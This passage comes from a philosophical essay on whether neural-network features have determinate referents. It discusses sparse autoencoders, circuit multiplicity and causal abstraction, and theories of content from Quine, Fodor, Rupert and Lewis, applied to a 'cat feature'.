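| Dog | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Cat and dog | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of numbers measures activity along two directions in the same plane, and mathematicians call such a pair of directions a basis. We get the same outputs whichever basis we use, even after an intervention. If we set *b₂* to zero for the photograph of the cat, the score falls from 12 to 4. In the first basis, the same change lowers *a₁* from 4 to 2 and raises *a₂* from 0 to 2, which also gives a score of 4.

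*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that if a simple algorithm matches a network under all corresponding interventions, it also matches any one-to-one redescription of that network. The match therefore doesn't show where the algorithm's variables are in the network.

A change of basis resembles a proxy function, since both are reversible mappings that leave the outputs unchanged. But a proxy function keeps *a₁* as the vehicle and changes what it refers to, perhaps from cats to cherries, while a change of basis replaces *a₁* and *a₂* with different vehicles. We can describe what these new vehicles respond to in ordinary terms. The layer's whole state indicates the same thing in both bases; for the first photograph, (4, 0) in one basis and (4, 4) in the other both indicate a cat and no dog.

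Quine's linguist faces a similar choice, because the linguist has to divide a stream of sound into words before asking what each word refers to. Two linguists who divided it differently could agree about what every sentence means but would still disagree about which terms the language has.

The choice of basis is also more open to evidence than the choice between cats and cat parts. A photograph of only a cat gives one non-zero number in the first basis and two in the second, so a researcher who expects sparse activity will prefer the first. The network's calculation can also be evidence for a basis. Suppose the layer replaces negative numbers with zero. If its neurons carried *b₁* and *b₂*, the −4 for the dog would become 0 and the dog's score for "cat" would rise from −4 to 4, so we can't swap the bases in such a layer without changing the outputs.

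The residual stream of a language model is different because the model doesn't apply a function of this kind to each number in the stream separately. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the outputs would stay the same. So the network's calculation gives its neurons a special status that the individual numbers in the residual stream lack.

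### What the outputs do fix

For the last layer of a language model, we can prove how much freedom is left. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of *n* numbers in that layer after a text *x*, and let *u*(*y*) be a fixed list of *n* numbers for each possible next token *y*. The model scores *y* by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results, which we write as *h*(*x*) · *u*(*y*). It then turns the scores into probabilities in such a way that, for any two tokens *y* and *y₀*,

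log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y₀* | *x*) = *h*(*x*) · (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y₀*)).

Suppose a second model, with lists *h′* and *u′* of the same length, gives every token the same probability after every text. Then

*h*(*x*) · (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y₀*)) = *h′*(*x*) · (*u′*(*y*) − *u′*(*y₀*)).

Now take *n* different tokens *y* for which the differences *u*(*y*) − *u*(*y₀*) are independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and assume the same holds in the second model. This gives *n* equations for the *n* entries of *h*(*x*), and solving them gives

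*h*(*x*) = *A h′*(*x*),

where *A* is a table of numbers that is the same for every text. The two models' states are therefore the same up to a linear transformation, which may rotate, reflect, stretch or skew the space. If some weighted sum of the entries picks out texts about cats in one model, some weighted sum will do so in the other.

This is a substantial result, but it doesn't identify individual features. For any reversible *A*, we can build a second model with the same outputs by adjusting the token lists to match. The outputs therefore don't determine which directions are the axes, or even the distances and angles between states, which most of the geometric comparisons above relied on. The proof also requires exactly equal outputs and applies only to the layer from which the model computes its scores.

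To recover individual features, we need further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover underlying variables from unlabelled data without additional structure. Their own method uses pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the changes are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

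*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar warning about sparse autoencoders, which can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose a network has directions *d₁* and *d₂* that are always active at the same strength, *z*. Their joint contribution is

*zd₁* + *zd₂* = *z*(*d₁* + *d₂*),

so a dictionary with one element along *d₁* + *d₂* reconstructs it perfectly.

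We might compare these two directions to Quine's rival interpretations, which apply in all the same situations. Imagine that a network had one direction, *d₁*, for cats and another, *d₂*, for undetached cat parts. No photograph would activate one without the other. But a researcher could push the activations along *d₁* alone, then *d₂* alone, and see whether the effects differ. This experiment is impossible if a single direction could refer either to cats or to undetached cat parts, because there is only one direction to push along.

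### Dictionaries that change with size

A sparse autoencoder selects between bases by penalising activity. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

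The researchers trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 elements, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They then added elements from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding an element whose direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, the 1,536-element dictionary had an element for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-element dictionary had nothing like it.

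Other elements of the larger dictionaries combined several elements of the smaller ones. The researchers illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six elements, one for each colour and shape, and a larger one might have nine, including one for blue squares. The training formula for sparse autoencoders may favour the nine. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and a blue square activates each at strength 1. With a separate element for each, the penalty is 2*λ*. A single element of length one, pointing halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41*λ*.

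To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 elements. An element for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Across the whole dictionary, such parts accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions.

This affects Evans's argument from compounds such as "white rabbit". If a dictionary has one element for white rabbits, there are no separate contributions from "white" and "rabbit" to interpret. A smaller dictionary for the same network may have one element for white things and another for rabbits. We can't use a dictionary's structure as evidence of how the network combines concepts unless we have independent reason to think the network divides its concepts the same way.

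### The same data, a different seed

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then matched each element of one dictionary with an element of the other so that the average similarity between matched elements was as high as possible. They needed this step because two dictionaries may list the same elements in a different order, which isn't a real difference.

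They counted an element as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same element in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For dictionaries of about 32,000 elements trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared only 42% of their elements. For larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

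The unshared elements aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. The nearest element in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Their results are good evidence that a single run doesn't produce such a list, but weaker evidence that none exists. Training a sparse autoencoder can get stuck at many different solutions, so a network could have one correct set of features that the method often misses. The overlap also depends on the method. It increased with longer training, and dictionaries trained with a penalty like the one in the formula above agreed more than those that kept a fixed number of the strongest activations.

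### Many circuits in a tiny network

Researchers can check every candidate explanation of a network if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logical steps can produce this result in several ways. One is to compute "*P* or *Q*" and "not both" and require both to be true. Another is to compute "*P* but not *Q*" and "*Q* but not *P*" and require at least one to be true.

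The researchers searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 and could interpret each one in about 536 ways, on average, by assigning logical steps to its neurons. They didn't count the additional interpretations that come from swapping "true" and "false", which turned "and" into "or" in the electronic component.

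They also worked in the reverse order, first choosing two algorithms for "exclusive or" and then looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 places. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had only one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

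Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues show why with an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only *A* or only *B* gives the right outputs. The two circuits are equally simple, and swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so there is no way to choose between them using a criterion that treats the two nodes alike.

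| Experiment | Network | *A* only | *B* only | *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, *A* set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, *B* set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two experiments decide between the candidates, because only the circuit with both nodes predicts all four outputs. The candidates had tied because there were too few experiments. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and finding them may be very hard. But Quine's problem is different, since he claimed that the rival translations would fit every possible experiment.

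### When any algorithm fits

Matching an algorithm to a network under intervention is called causal abstraction. Researchers usually test it with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the part of its state that supposedly holds some variable with the corresponding part of its state on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The part need not be a set of neurons, because a researcher can first apply an alignment map, which redescribes the layer's state in new coordinates, as we did with *b₁* and *b₂*.

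Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in each layer. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would do, and sets the network to a state that produces the matching output.

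The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to supply the recipient's name. The researchers tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a sufficiently flexible map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only for a fully trained model.

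Putnam's reinterpretation of "A cat is on a mat" similarly let the referent of "cat" depend on the situation. David Lewis's remedy was to restrict reference to fairly natural groupings. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones is a similar remedy for vehicles, and these experiments show that it excludes at least some bad explanations. But we need a reason to think that networks store their information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that the restriction isn't sufficient, because some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable the researcher was looking for.

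### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested so many regions that some were bound to predict it by chance.

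Interpretability researchers can use random networks as a control, much as neuroscientists used a dead salmon in an fMRI study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They had another language model describe each element of the autoencoders, then tested how well the description predicted which tokens would activate that element. The scores were often similar for the trained and random models.

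Those random models did contain something to describe. If the word "cat" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random weights will turn it into a fairly distinctive pattern, and "the word *cat*" accurately describes an element that detects this pattern. Heap and colleagues found that most elements from the random models responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, elements from later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if training had produced more abstract features. A high score therefore shows that a description fits, but not that training produced the thing it describes.

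Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing every finding with the same method's results on random networks. They tried this with probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results did not reliably distinguish BERT from 100 randomised copies of it at any layer. This is strong evidence that we can infer little about what a network has learned from success at such a probing task.

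They also argue that researchers should report all the explanations that fit equally well, not just the one their method returned. Someone who believes that a network really implements one particular algorithm can accept this advice, since they also need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

### The case for neurons

In late 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reconsiders evidence from 2019, when Cammarata and Chris Olah described a circuit in an image classifier that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks that no later neuron recovers the car feature, and that superposition is the wrong explanation for the classifier's confusing neurons.

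Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that classifier were easy to interpret. Cammarata then changed the design in ways that help deep networks learn, but kept the size and the training images the same, and at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

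Cammarata also examined Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron may seem to have unrelated functions because one developed from another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

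Experiments by Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, support this picture. A model given their descriptions of neurons could write texts that activated those neurons more strongly than any text in a ten-billion-token collection. Arora and colleagues independently found that neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and the study of neurons by Anthropic Fellows points to the same conclusion. But another Goodfire post says that neurons don't always correspond to interpretable computations and that the best way to divide up a network isn't obvious.

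These studies make a good case that neurons are worth studying directly, and they are evidence against the view that we have to translate a network into a learned dictionary before we can understand it. But more than one basis can be easy to describe. In the example of cats and dogs, all four numbers have short descriptions: "cats", "dogs", "pets" and "cats rather than dogs". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what we count as one thing. A neuron active for both cats and dogs responds to two things if we list the animals separately, but one if we call them pets.

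A better reason to favour neurons is that the network applies its function *φ* to each neuron's total separately, whatever labels we use. If *φ* replaces negative totals with zero, we can reorder the neurons, or double the weights into one and halve the weights out of it, but we can't generally mix two neurons as we mixed *a₁* and *a₂*. So there is a definite fact about which units the network calculates in this way, but it is less clear that these units are always the ones that represent something, since many neurons add to the same residual stream and later layers use their sum.

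Researchers can partly settle this question by saying what they mean by "feature". If features are the units to which the network applies *φ*, the neurons are the features. If they are the units that give the sparsest accurate reconstruction, a different set may qualify. Each definition can give a definite answer, and the answers need not conflict. A disagreement about whether "cat" refers to cats or cat parts seems harder to resolve this way, because both sides think they already know what they mean by "refers".

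### How the two questions are related

Settling which features a network has doesn't settle what any of them refers to. Suppose everyone accepts that the network's features are its neurons and that neuron 12 is its only cat feature. We can still read neuron 12 as referring to cats, 99% cat parts or cat time-slices, and a proxy function can still reassign the referents of all the neurons together.

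Suppose that *a₁* and *a₂* are no better than *b₁* and *b₂* as a list of the network's features, but that a correct theory of content fixes what each vehicle represents. Then it could be determinate that *a₁* represents cats and *b₁* represents pets. Having two lists of vehicles would threaten reference no more than having two languages does.

The two kinds of indeterminacy are therefore independent, and a network could have both. A researcher would then have to choose a list of features before choosing a reading for each, and evidence that settled the first choice could leave the second as open as before. An unsettled list would also be a problem for Wright's argument from simple concepts, which depends on knowing which of the network's states are simple.

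## Do causes, training or natural kinds select cats?

If nothing inside the network shows whether its cat feature refers to cats or to one of the rivals that coincide with them, the answer may depend on something outside it: what activates the feature, why training produced it, or which things in the world form a natural kind.

### Which cause counts?

Causal theories of content start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

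Judy's face was also in front of the camera, and so was the stage of Judy that existed when the shutter opened. A photograph of a cat raises the same question, because the light that reaches the camera comes from the side of the cat facing it. If the referent has to be the smallest thing that would have produced the same photograph, the cat feature refers to visible cat surfaces, which are parts of cats.

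We could reply that a cat has effects through its parts, just as a car dents a gatepost although only its bumper touches the post. The cat is then a cause of the photograph, but so are its surface, its present time-slice and all of it except its heart. All of these can be causes at once, so finding one gives us no reason to exclude the others.

### Asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor proposed the best-known way of choosing among causes in 1987 and refined it in 1990. He wanted to solve the disjunction problem, in which a fox at dusk activates the state that a cat normally activates. On his theory, a state means cats if it meets three conditions:

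1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because cats do, and cats would still cause the state if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so it isn't just a matter of which cause came first.

The second condition gives the theory its name, asymmetric dependence. If we retrained a network so that its cat feature no longer responded to foxes at dusk, the feature could still respond to cats. If we retrained it to ignore cats, it would presumably ignore foxes too, since a fox activates it only by looking like a cat. The responses to foxes depend on the responses to cats but not the other way round, so the responses to foxes are errors.

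The same test has a different result for a coincident rival:

| Candidate | If the feature stopped responding to cats | If it stopped responding to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes at dusk | it would stop responding to foxes | it would still respond to cats |
| Undetached cat parts | it would stop responding to the parts | it would stop responding to cats |
| Cat time-slices | it would stop responding to the slices | it would stop responding to cats |

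In the last two rows the dependence is symmetric, so the second condition excludes cats, cat parts and time-slices as the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. On Fodor's conditions, a thought that both minerals caused could not mean jadeite or nephrite, or, for similar reasons, jade. Chemists eventually learned to distinguish the minerals, but nobody will ever be able to show a network a cat without also showing it undetached cat parts.

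Fodor's full statement of the second condition covers only things that cause the state *as* things of their kind. A defender could say that undetached cat parts activate the feature only as belonging to cats, so they don't count as a separate cause. Someone who prefers the rival interpretation could answer that cats activate it only as things with visible parts. The condition doesn't determine which description to use.

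The theory has trouble selecting cats even without Quine's alternative referents. A cat produces a pattern of pixels, and the pattern activates the feature. If all cats came to look like hedgehogs, they would stop activating the feature, but the old pattern would still activate it. If the feature stopped responding to the pattern, cats would stop activating it too. The feature's response to cats therefore depends asymmetrically on its response to the pattern, so the theory implies that the feature means the pattern. Real cats produce many patterns, however, and there may be no single pattern on which all the other responses depend. In that case, the theory implies that the feature has no content. This argument requires a link between cats and pixels that could have been different. No such link connects cats with their undetached parts, so the theory can't choose between cats and those parts,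 even though it wrongly selects pixels over cats.

Another difficulty, which Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised in 1994, is that a microelectrode could probably trigger any brain state, even if the state's usual causes did not. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in neural networks by steering. They can activate the cat feature with no cat in the input, and could do so even if the feature had never responded to cats. No feature meets the second condition unless we can justify ignoring causes that bypass the input.

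Fodor recognised that his theory didn't separate rabbits from rabbit parts, so he added the test of whether a thinker accepts "That is a rabbit and an ear". The test works only if the combinations a thinker tends to reject reliably match those that are in fact impossible. Fodor's example of a mechanism that maintains a correlation was the police, who arrest counterfeiters and so ensure that most things that look like dollar bills are dollar bills. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complain that he described no such mechanism for rabbits and rabbit parts.

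They propose looking more closely at the causes. Rabbits and rabbit parts always occur together, but they have different causal powers. If the causal powers of whole rabbits explain why the word "rabbit" is correlated with rabbits, then the word means rabbits.

This argument works well against small parts, because a paw can't produce the outline of a whole animal. It works less well against the part of a cat that includes everything but its heart. That part can't pump blood, but it reflects exactly the same light as the whole cat. If only the powers that affect the camera matter, this part and the whole cat are equally good candidates for what the feature refers to. If other powers matter too, we need to know why a power that never affects the network should bear on what the network represents.

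Robert Rupert's 1999 "best test" theory replaces laws with frequencies. On this theory, a mental symbol for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members most reliably trigger it when the thinker meets them. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the feature was active for 95 of the 100 with cats and for 5 others. Suppose that those 5 all show foxes, that 50 of the 1,000 images show foxes, and that no image shows both animals.

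| Candidate | Images that contain it | Activations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Foxes | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Cats or foxes | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| Undetached cat parts | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Cat time-slices | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Cats activate a cat feature more reliably than foxes do, and more reliably than the class "cats or foxes", so comparing frequencies handles errors well. But the frequencies are the same for cats, cat parts and time-slices of cats. Rupert's theory can still select cats because it considers only natural kinds, and biologists have a use for the kind *cat* but not for the kind *undetached cat part*. Its reply to Quine therefore depends entirely on the restriction to natural kinds rather than on causes. The frequencies can also select the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make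 a small child think of pigs more reliably than real pigs do. Likewise, if the word "kitten" activates a cat feature more reliably than photographs of cats do, the feature might refer to the word.

### What training rewards

Another family of theories, called teleosemantic, explains what a state represents by what the state is for. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a state's function might likewise be to indicate cats even when a fox activates it. In the classic versions, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, a state gets its function from having helped to guide successful behaviour in the past.

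In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) recommend these theories to machine-learning researchers. They argue that the convergence Huh and colleagues found between models cannot show what the models represent, because we can't tell correct activations from errors by comparing patterns of activity. An obvious objection is that networks did not evolve. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a man. On the classic theories, the copy's thoughts are about nothing because it has no evolutionary history. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that learning can also create functions. The swamp copy would acquire contents as it learned from its successes and failures, and so could a network.

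Training certainly gives a network a standard of success. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a classifier gives to "cat" for image *x*, and let *y*(*x*) be 1 if the image has the label "cat" and 0 if it doesn't. A common measure of error over *N* images is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) + (1 − *y*(*x*)) log(1 − *q*(*x*))].

If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a tabby, the photograph contributes −log 0.9, or about 0.105, to the sum. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces *L*.

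Accurate labels for cats are also accurate labels for undetached cat parts and cat time-slices, so we can describe the loss *L* as the classifier's error about any of the three. The value of *L* and every weight update are the same under each description. "Training kept this feature because it helped to detect cats" and "Training kept this feature because it helped to detect undetached cat parts" therefore describe the same training history.

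Fodor made this complaint about natural selection. If every small dark thing that moves near a frog is a fly, the frog eats equally well whether we say it is hunting flies or small dark moving things. Supporters of teleosemantics often reply that we should ask what explains the frog's success, and that flies nourish frogs because they are food, not because they are dark.

This reply has some force when a system acts on the world. Imagine a robot that leaves food for cats, and whose designers keep whichever version has the healthiest cats after a month. Ears and momentary stages of cats don't eat or digest food, so the best explanation of the robot's success involves whole animals that last for weeks. This doesn't fully rule out the rival interpretations, since food for one stage could be said to nourish its later counterparts, and a cat without one of its whiskers eats as much as the whole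 cat. But the robot's function gives us a reason to prefer lasting, more or less complete cats. An image classifier has no such function, because it only has to match the labels to succeed.

### The people who wrote the labels

People supplied the labels. If they were labelling cats, perhaps they gave the classifier the function of detecting cats.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever defend an account of this kind. They think the content of an AI system, like the value of a banknote, depends on relations to people and surroundings, so it is a mistake to look for the content in the system's calculations or the value in the banknote's molecules. This is a form of externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head help to determine what the speaker's words refer to. In Saul Kripke's version, somebody introduces a name for a thing, and others pick it up, intending to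 use it for the same thing. A later speaker refers to that thing by belonging to this chain, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false.

A classifier intends nothing and attends no naming ceremonies. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for something in its history that could have the same role, and they suggest training on examples that people have labelled. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that judges whether borrowers are high risk. They consider two versions of the idea:

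- The network's output stands for the property that the examples with a given label in fact share.
- The output stands for the property that the person who wrote the labels intended to mark.

The difference matters if the labeller makes mistakes. Suppose Pat, the labeller, wrongly marks three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The examples marked "high risk" then share the property of being high risk or being A, B or C. On the second version, the output still stands for high risk, because that is what Pat meant.

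The first version again fails to select cats, since the correctly labelled photographs all contain cats, cat parts and time-slices of cats. The second favours cats if the labeller meant cats, which answers the question about the network but raises the same question about the labeller. If nothing determines that a labeller's word "cat" refers to cats and not to undetached cat parts, the network can't inherit a determinate referent from it.

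Cappelen and Dever also show that the choice of error measure could affect content. Suppose a network gives a high-risk borrower a 0.01 probability of being high risk, then lowers it to 0.001. The penalty rises from 2 to 3 on a base-10 logarithmic measure, but only from 1.9602 to 1.996 on the Brier score, which squares the errors. Networks trained on the two measures may therefore track somewhat different groups of people. But both measures compare outputs with labels, and no measure of this type will distinguish two properties that always give the same labels.

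Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle of Timothy Williamson's to choose between versions of their account. We should prefer the version on which we, the interpreters, gain the most knowledge from the system. This principle doesn't favor cats over undetached cat parts either, because whichever one we take the output to report, we can infer that the other exists too.

One might drop content and treat the output simply as evidence. The cat feature is equally good evidence of a cat, a cat part and a time-slice of a cat, so we would never have to choose. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is as easy as it sounds. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a stop-sign detector fail, so it isn't obvious what the detector reliably indicates. They suspect that a good enough theory of its reliability would come close to being a theory of its content.

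Language models learn from human-written text, so their words may inherit reference more directly. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) respond to the objection that such a model has been trained only on strings of symbols. They imagine Luke, who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke says something false about Peano when he repeats the sentence, whereas ants that happened to trace it in sand would say nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model that reads the sentence may belong to that community too, and if so, it can use the name to refer to Peano without any experience of him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it belongs.

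This is a plausible account of why a model's word "cat" is about the animals rather than about nothing. It doesn't explain why the word refers to cats rather than their parts, because a chain of speakers passes on whatever the word already referred to. At the start of the chain, somebody pointed at an animal and said "Let's call these cats", and Quine's argument applies to that person as it did to the first native speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference less determinate than ours.

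Features also differ from words in that people pass the word "cat" on to one another but don't pass on directions in activation space. A network that learns from unlabelled video may form a cat feature without receiving the word. Cappelen and Dever restrict their test case to outputs and leave internal states for later work. A feature that promotes the word "cat" might get its referent from the word, but we would need a reason to interpret the feature by its effects instead of its causes.

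### Lewis on natural properties

Rupert's theory needed natural kinds to favour cats. David Lewis made natural properties central to reference in two papers. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he observed that for any collection of things, however arbitrary, there is a property that exactly those things have. Very few of these properties explain anything. Lewis called a property natural if it makes the things that share it genuinely similar and helps determine what they can do. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these.

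In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis responded to the argument that we can rearrange the referents of all our words without changing any sentence's truth value. He argued that the correct interpretation best balances fit with what speakers say and eligibility, which is how natural the referents are. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism because natural properties seem to attract our words.

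The eligibility criterion handles proxies well because cats are simpler to define, and so more eligible, than their proxies. To state Putnam's reading of "cat", we have to define cats, cherries, mats and trees, and then say which of them the word applies to in which circumstances. To state the reading on which "cat" applies to the whole universe minus one cat, we have to define cats and then add the exception.

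Lewis's view also helps with a problem for Crispin Wright's argument. Speakers with a basic word, "ct", for a 99% cat part would find our concept of a cat more complicated than theirs. Lewis can reply that we should measure both definitions in the terms of fundamental physics rather than in either vocabulary. If the shortest definition of a 99% cat part includes the definition of a cat, then cats have the shorter definition and are the better candidate for what "cat" refers to.

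The kind *cat* is more natural than some of its rivals by a wider margin than others. Small cat parts form a poor kind because they have little in common. A whisker is dry and stiff, for example, while a tongue is wet and soft. The kind *cat* counts as natural largely because what we learn from one cat usually holds for others, but nearly all of it also holds for a cat's whole body minus its heart. Time-slices of cats may even have an advantage over cats. Lewis believed that lasting things are made up of momentary stages, and if he was right, the shortest definition of a lasting cat may have to mention its stages first.

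Lewis accepted a similar conclusion about near-complete cats. "Many, but Almost One" (1993) discusses Peter Geach's example of Tibbles, a cat with a thousand loose hairs. For each hair, there is a cat-like thing that includes everything but that hair. Counting the whole cat, we seem to have 1,001 candidates on one mat. Lewis thought our use of "Tibbles" had never settled exactly which one it names, and that we count one cat because the candidates overlap almost completely. So even a firm believer in natural properties can accept a little inscrutability, though much less than Quine's, since on Lewis's view no candidate is a cherry or a paw.

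### Is naturalness just more theory?

Putnam replied to any proposed further condition on reference that it is just more theory. Suppose we say that a word refers to the things that stand in a certain causal relation to its use. That statement also consists of words, and a permuted interpretation can make it true along with everything else we say.

In the three-object example, a function swapped Tibbles for the dog Rex. We can add the sentence "Tibbles causes us to say 'Tibbles'" to that example. On the new reading, "Tibbles" refers to Rex and "causes" holds between the proxies of causes and their effects, so the sentence is still true. The same goes for "is natural", because we could reinterpret "natural" so that it applies to the proxies of natural things.

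Lewis replied that this confuses meeting a condition with making the sentence that states it true. Suppose a law requires drivers to be at least 17. If a 12-year-old boy decides to use "17" to mean 12, his sentence "I am at least 17" is true, but he is still too young to drive. Similarly, a permuted interpretation can make the sentence "Our words refer to natural things" true while assigning unnatural things to our words. Lewis's condition still excludes that interpretation, because the referents must *be* natural, not just be called natural.

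The best reply to Lewis I find in Putnam's argument is to ask why this condition, and not some other, determines reference. Lewis needs reference to be the relation that meets his condition, and a critic can say that he has only defined a relation and named it "reference". But the critic is then asking for an argument for the condition, and no longer showing that every condition must fail. A defender of a causal theory can use the same defence. In the example, Rex does not cause anybody to say "Tibbles", whatever we use the word "causes" to mean.

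A different criticism concerns what Lewis's condition would select if we accepted it. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines the view that the best overall theory of a language determines what its words refer to. He thinks radical inscrutability threatens this view in particular, not every account of meaning. If the best theory is the one that makes our beliefs true with the simplest and most natural referents, it may not be about cats at all.

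Williams's argument uses a result from logic. Any consistent theory in ordinary logic has a model made up entirely of whole numbers, and if the theory is one we could actually write down, we can define in arithmetic what each predicate applies to. On this reading, "cat" applies to certain numbers and everything we believe is still true. The length of these definitions depends on our theory, whereas the standard definitions get longer the further cats are from fundamental physics. Suppose the arithmetical definitions take a million symbols. In a world where it takes ten million to define cats, mats and everything else we talk about in terms of the smallest particles, the arithmetical reading is more eligible because its definitions are shorter. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean, after the school that held that everything is number. It is hard to believe that people there would be talking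 about arithmetic without knowing it, or that we have to learn more physics to find out whether we are.

We can avoid this by requiring a causal link as well, since numbers don't reflect light. We can also give up Lewis's way of measuring naturalness. If some biological kinds are natural in their own right, however long their physical definitions are, then cats can be highly eligible in a Pythagorean world. Williams discusses this option as "emergence". It would make reference magnetism a better theory for words like "cat", but physics would no longer supply a single standard of naturalness. We would then need another way to show that *cat* is a more natural kind than *cat without a heart*.

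### Natural latents

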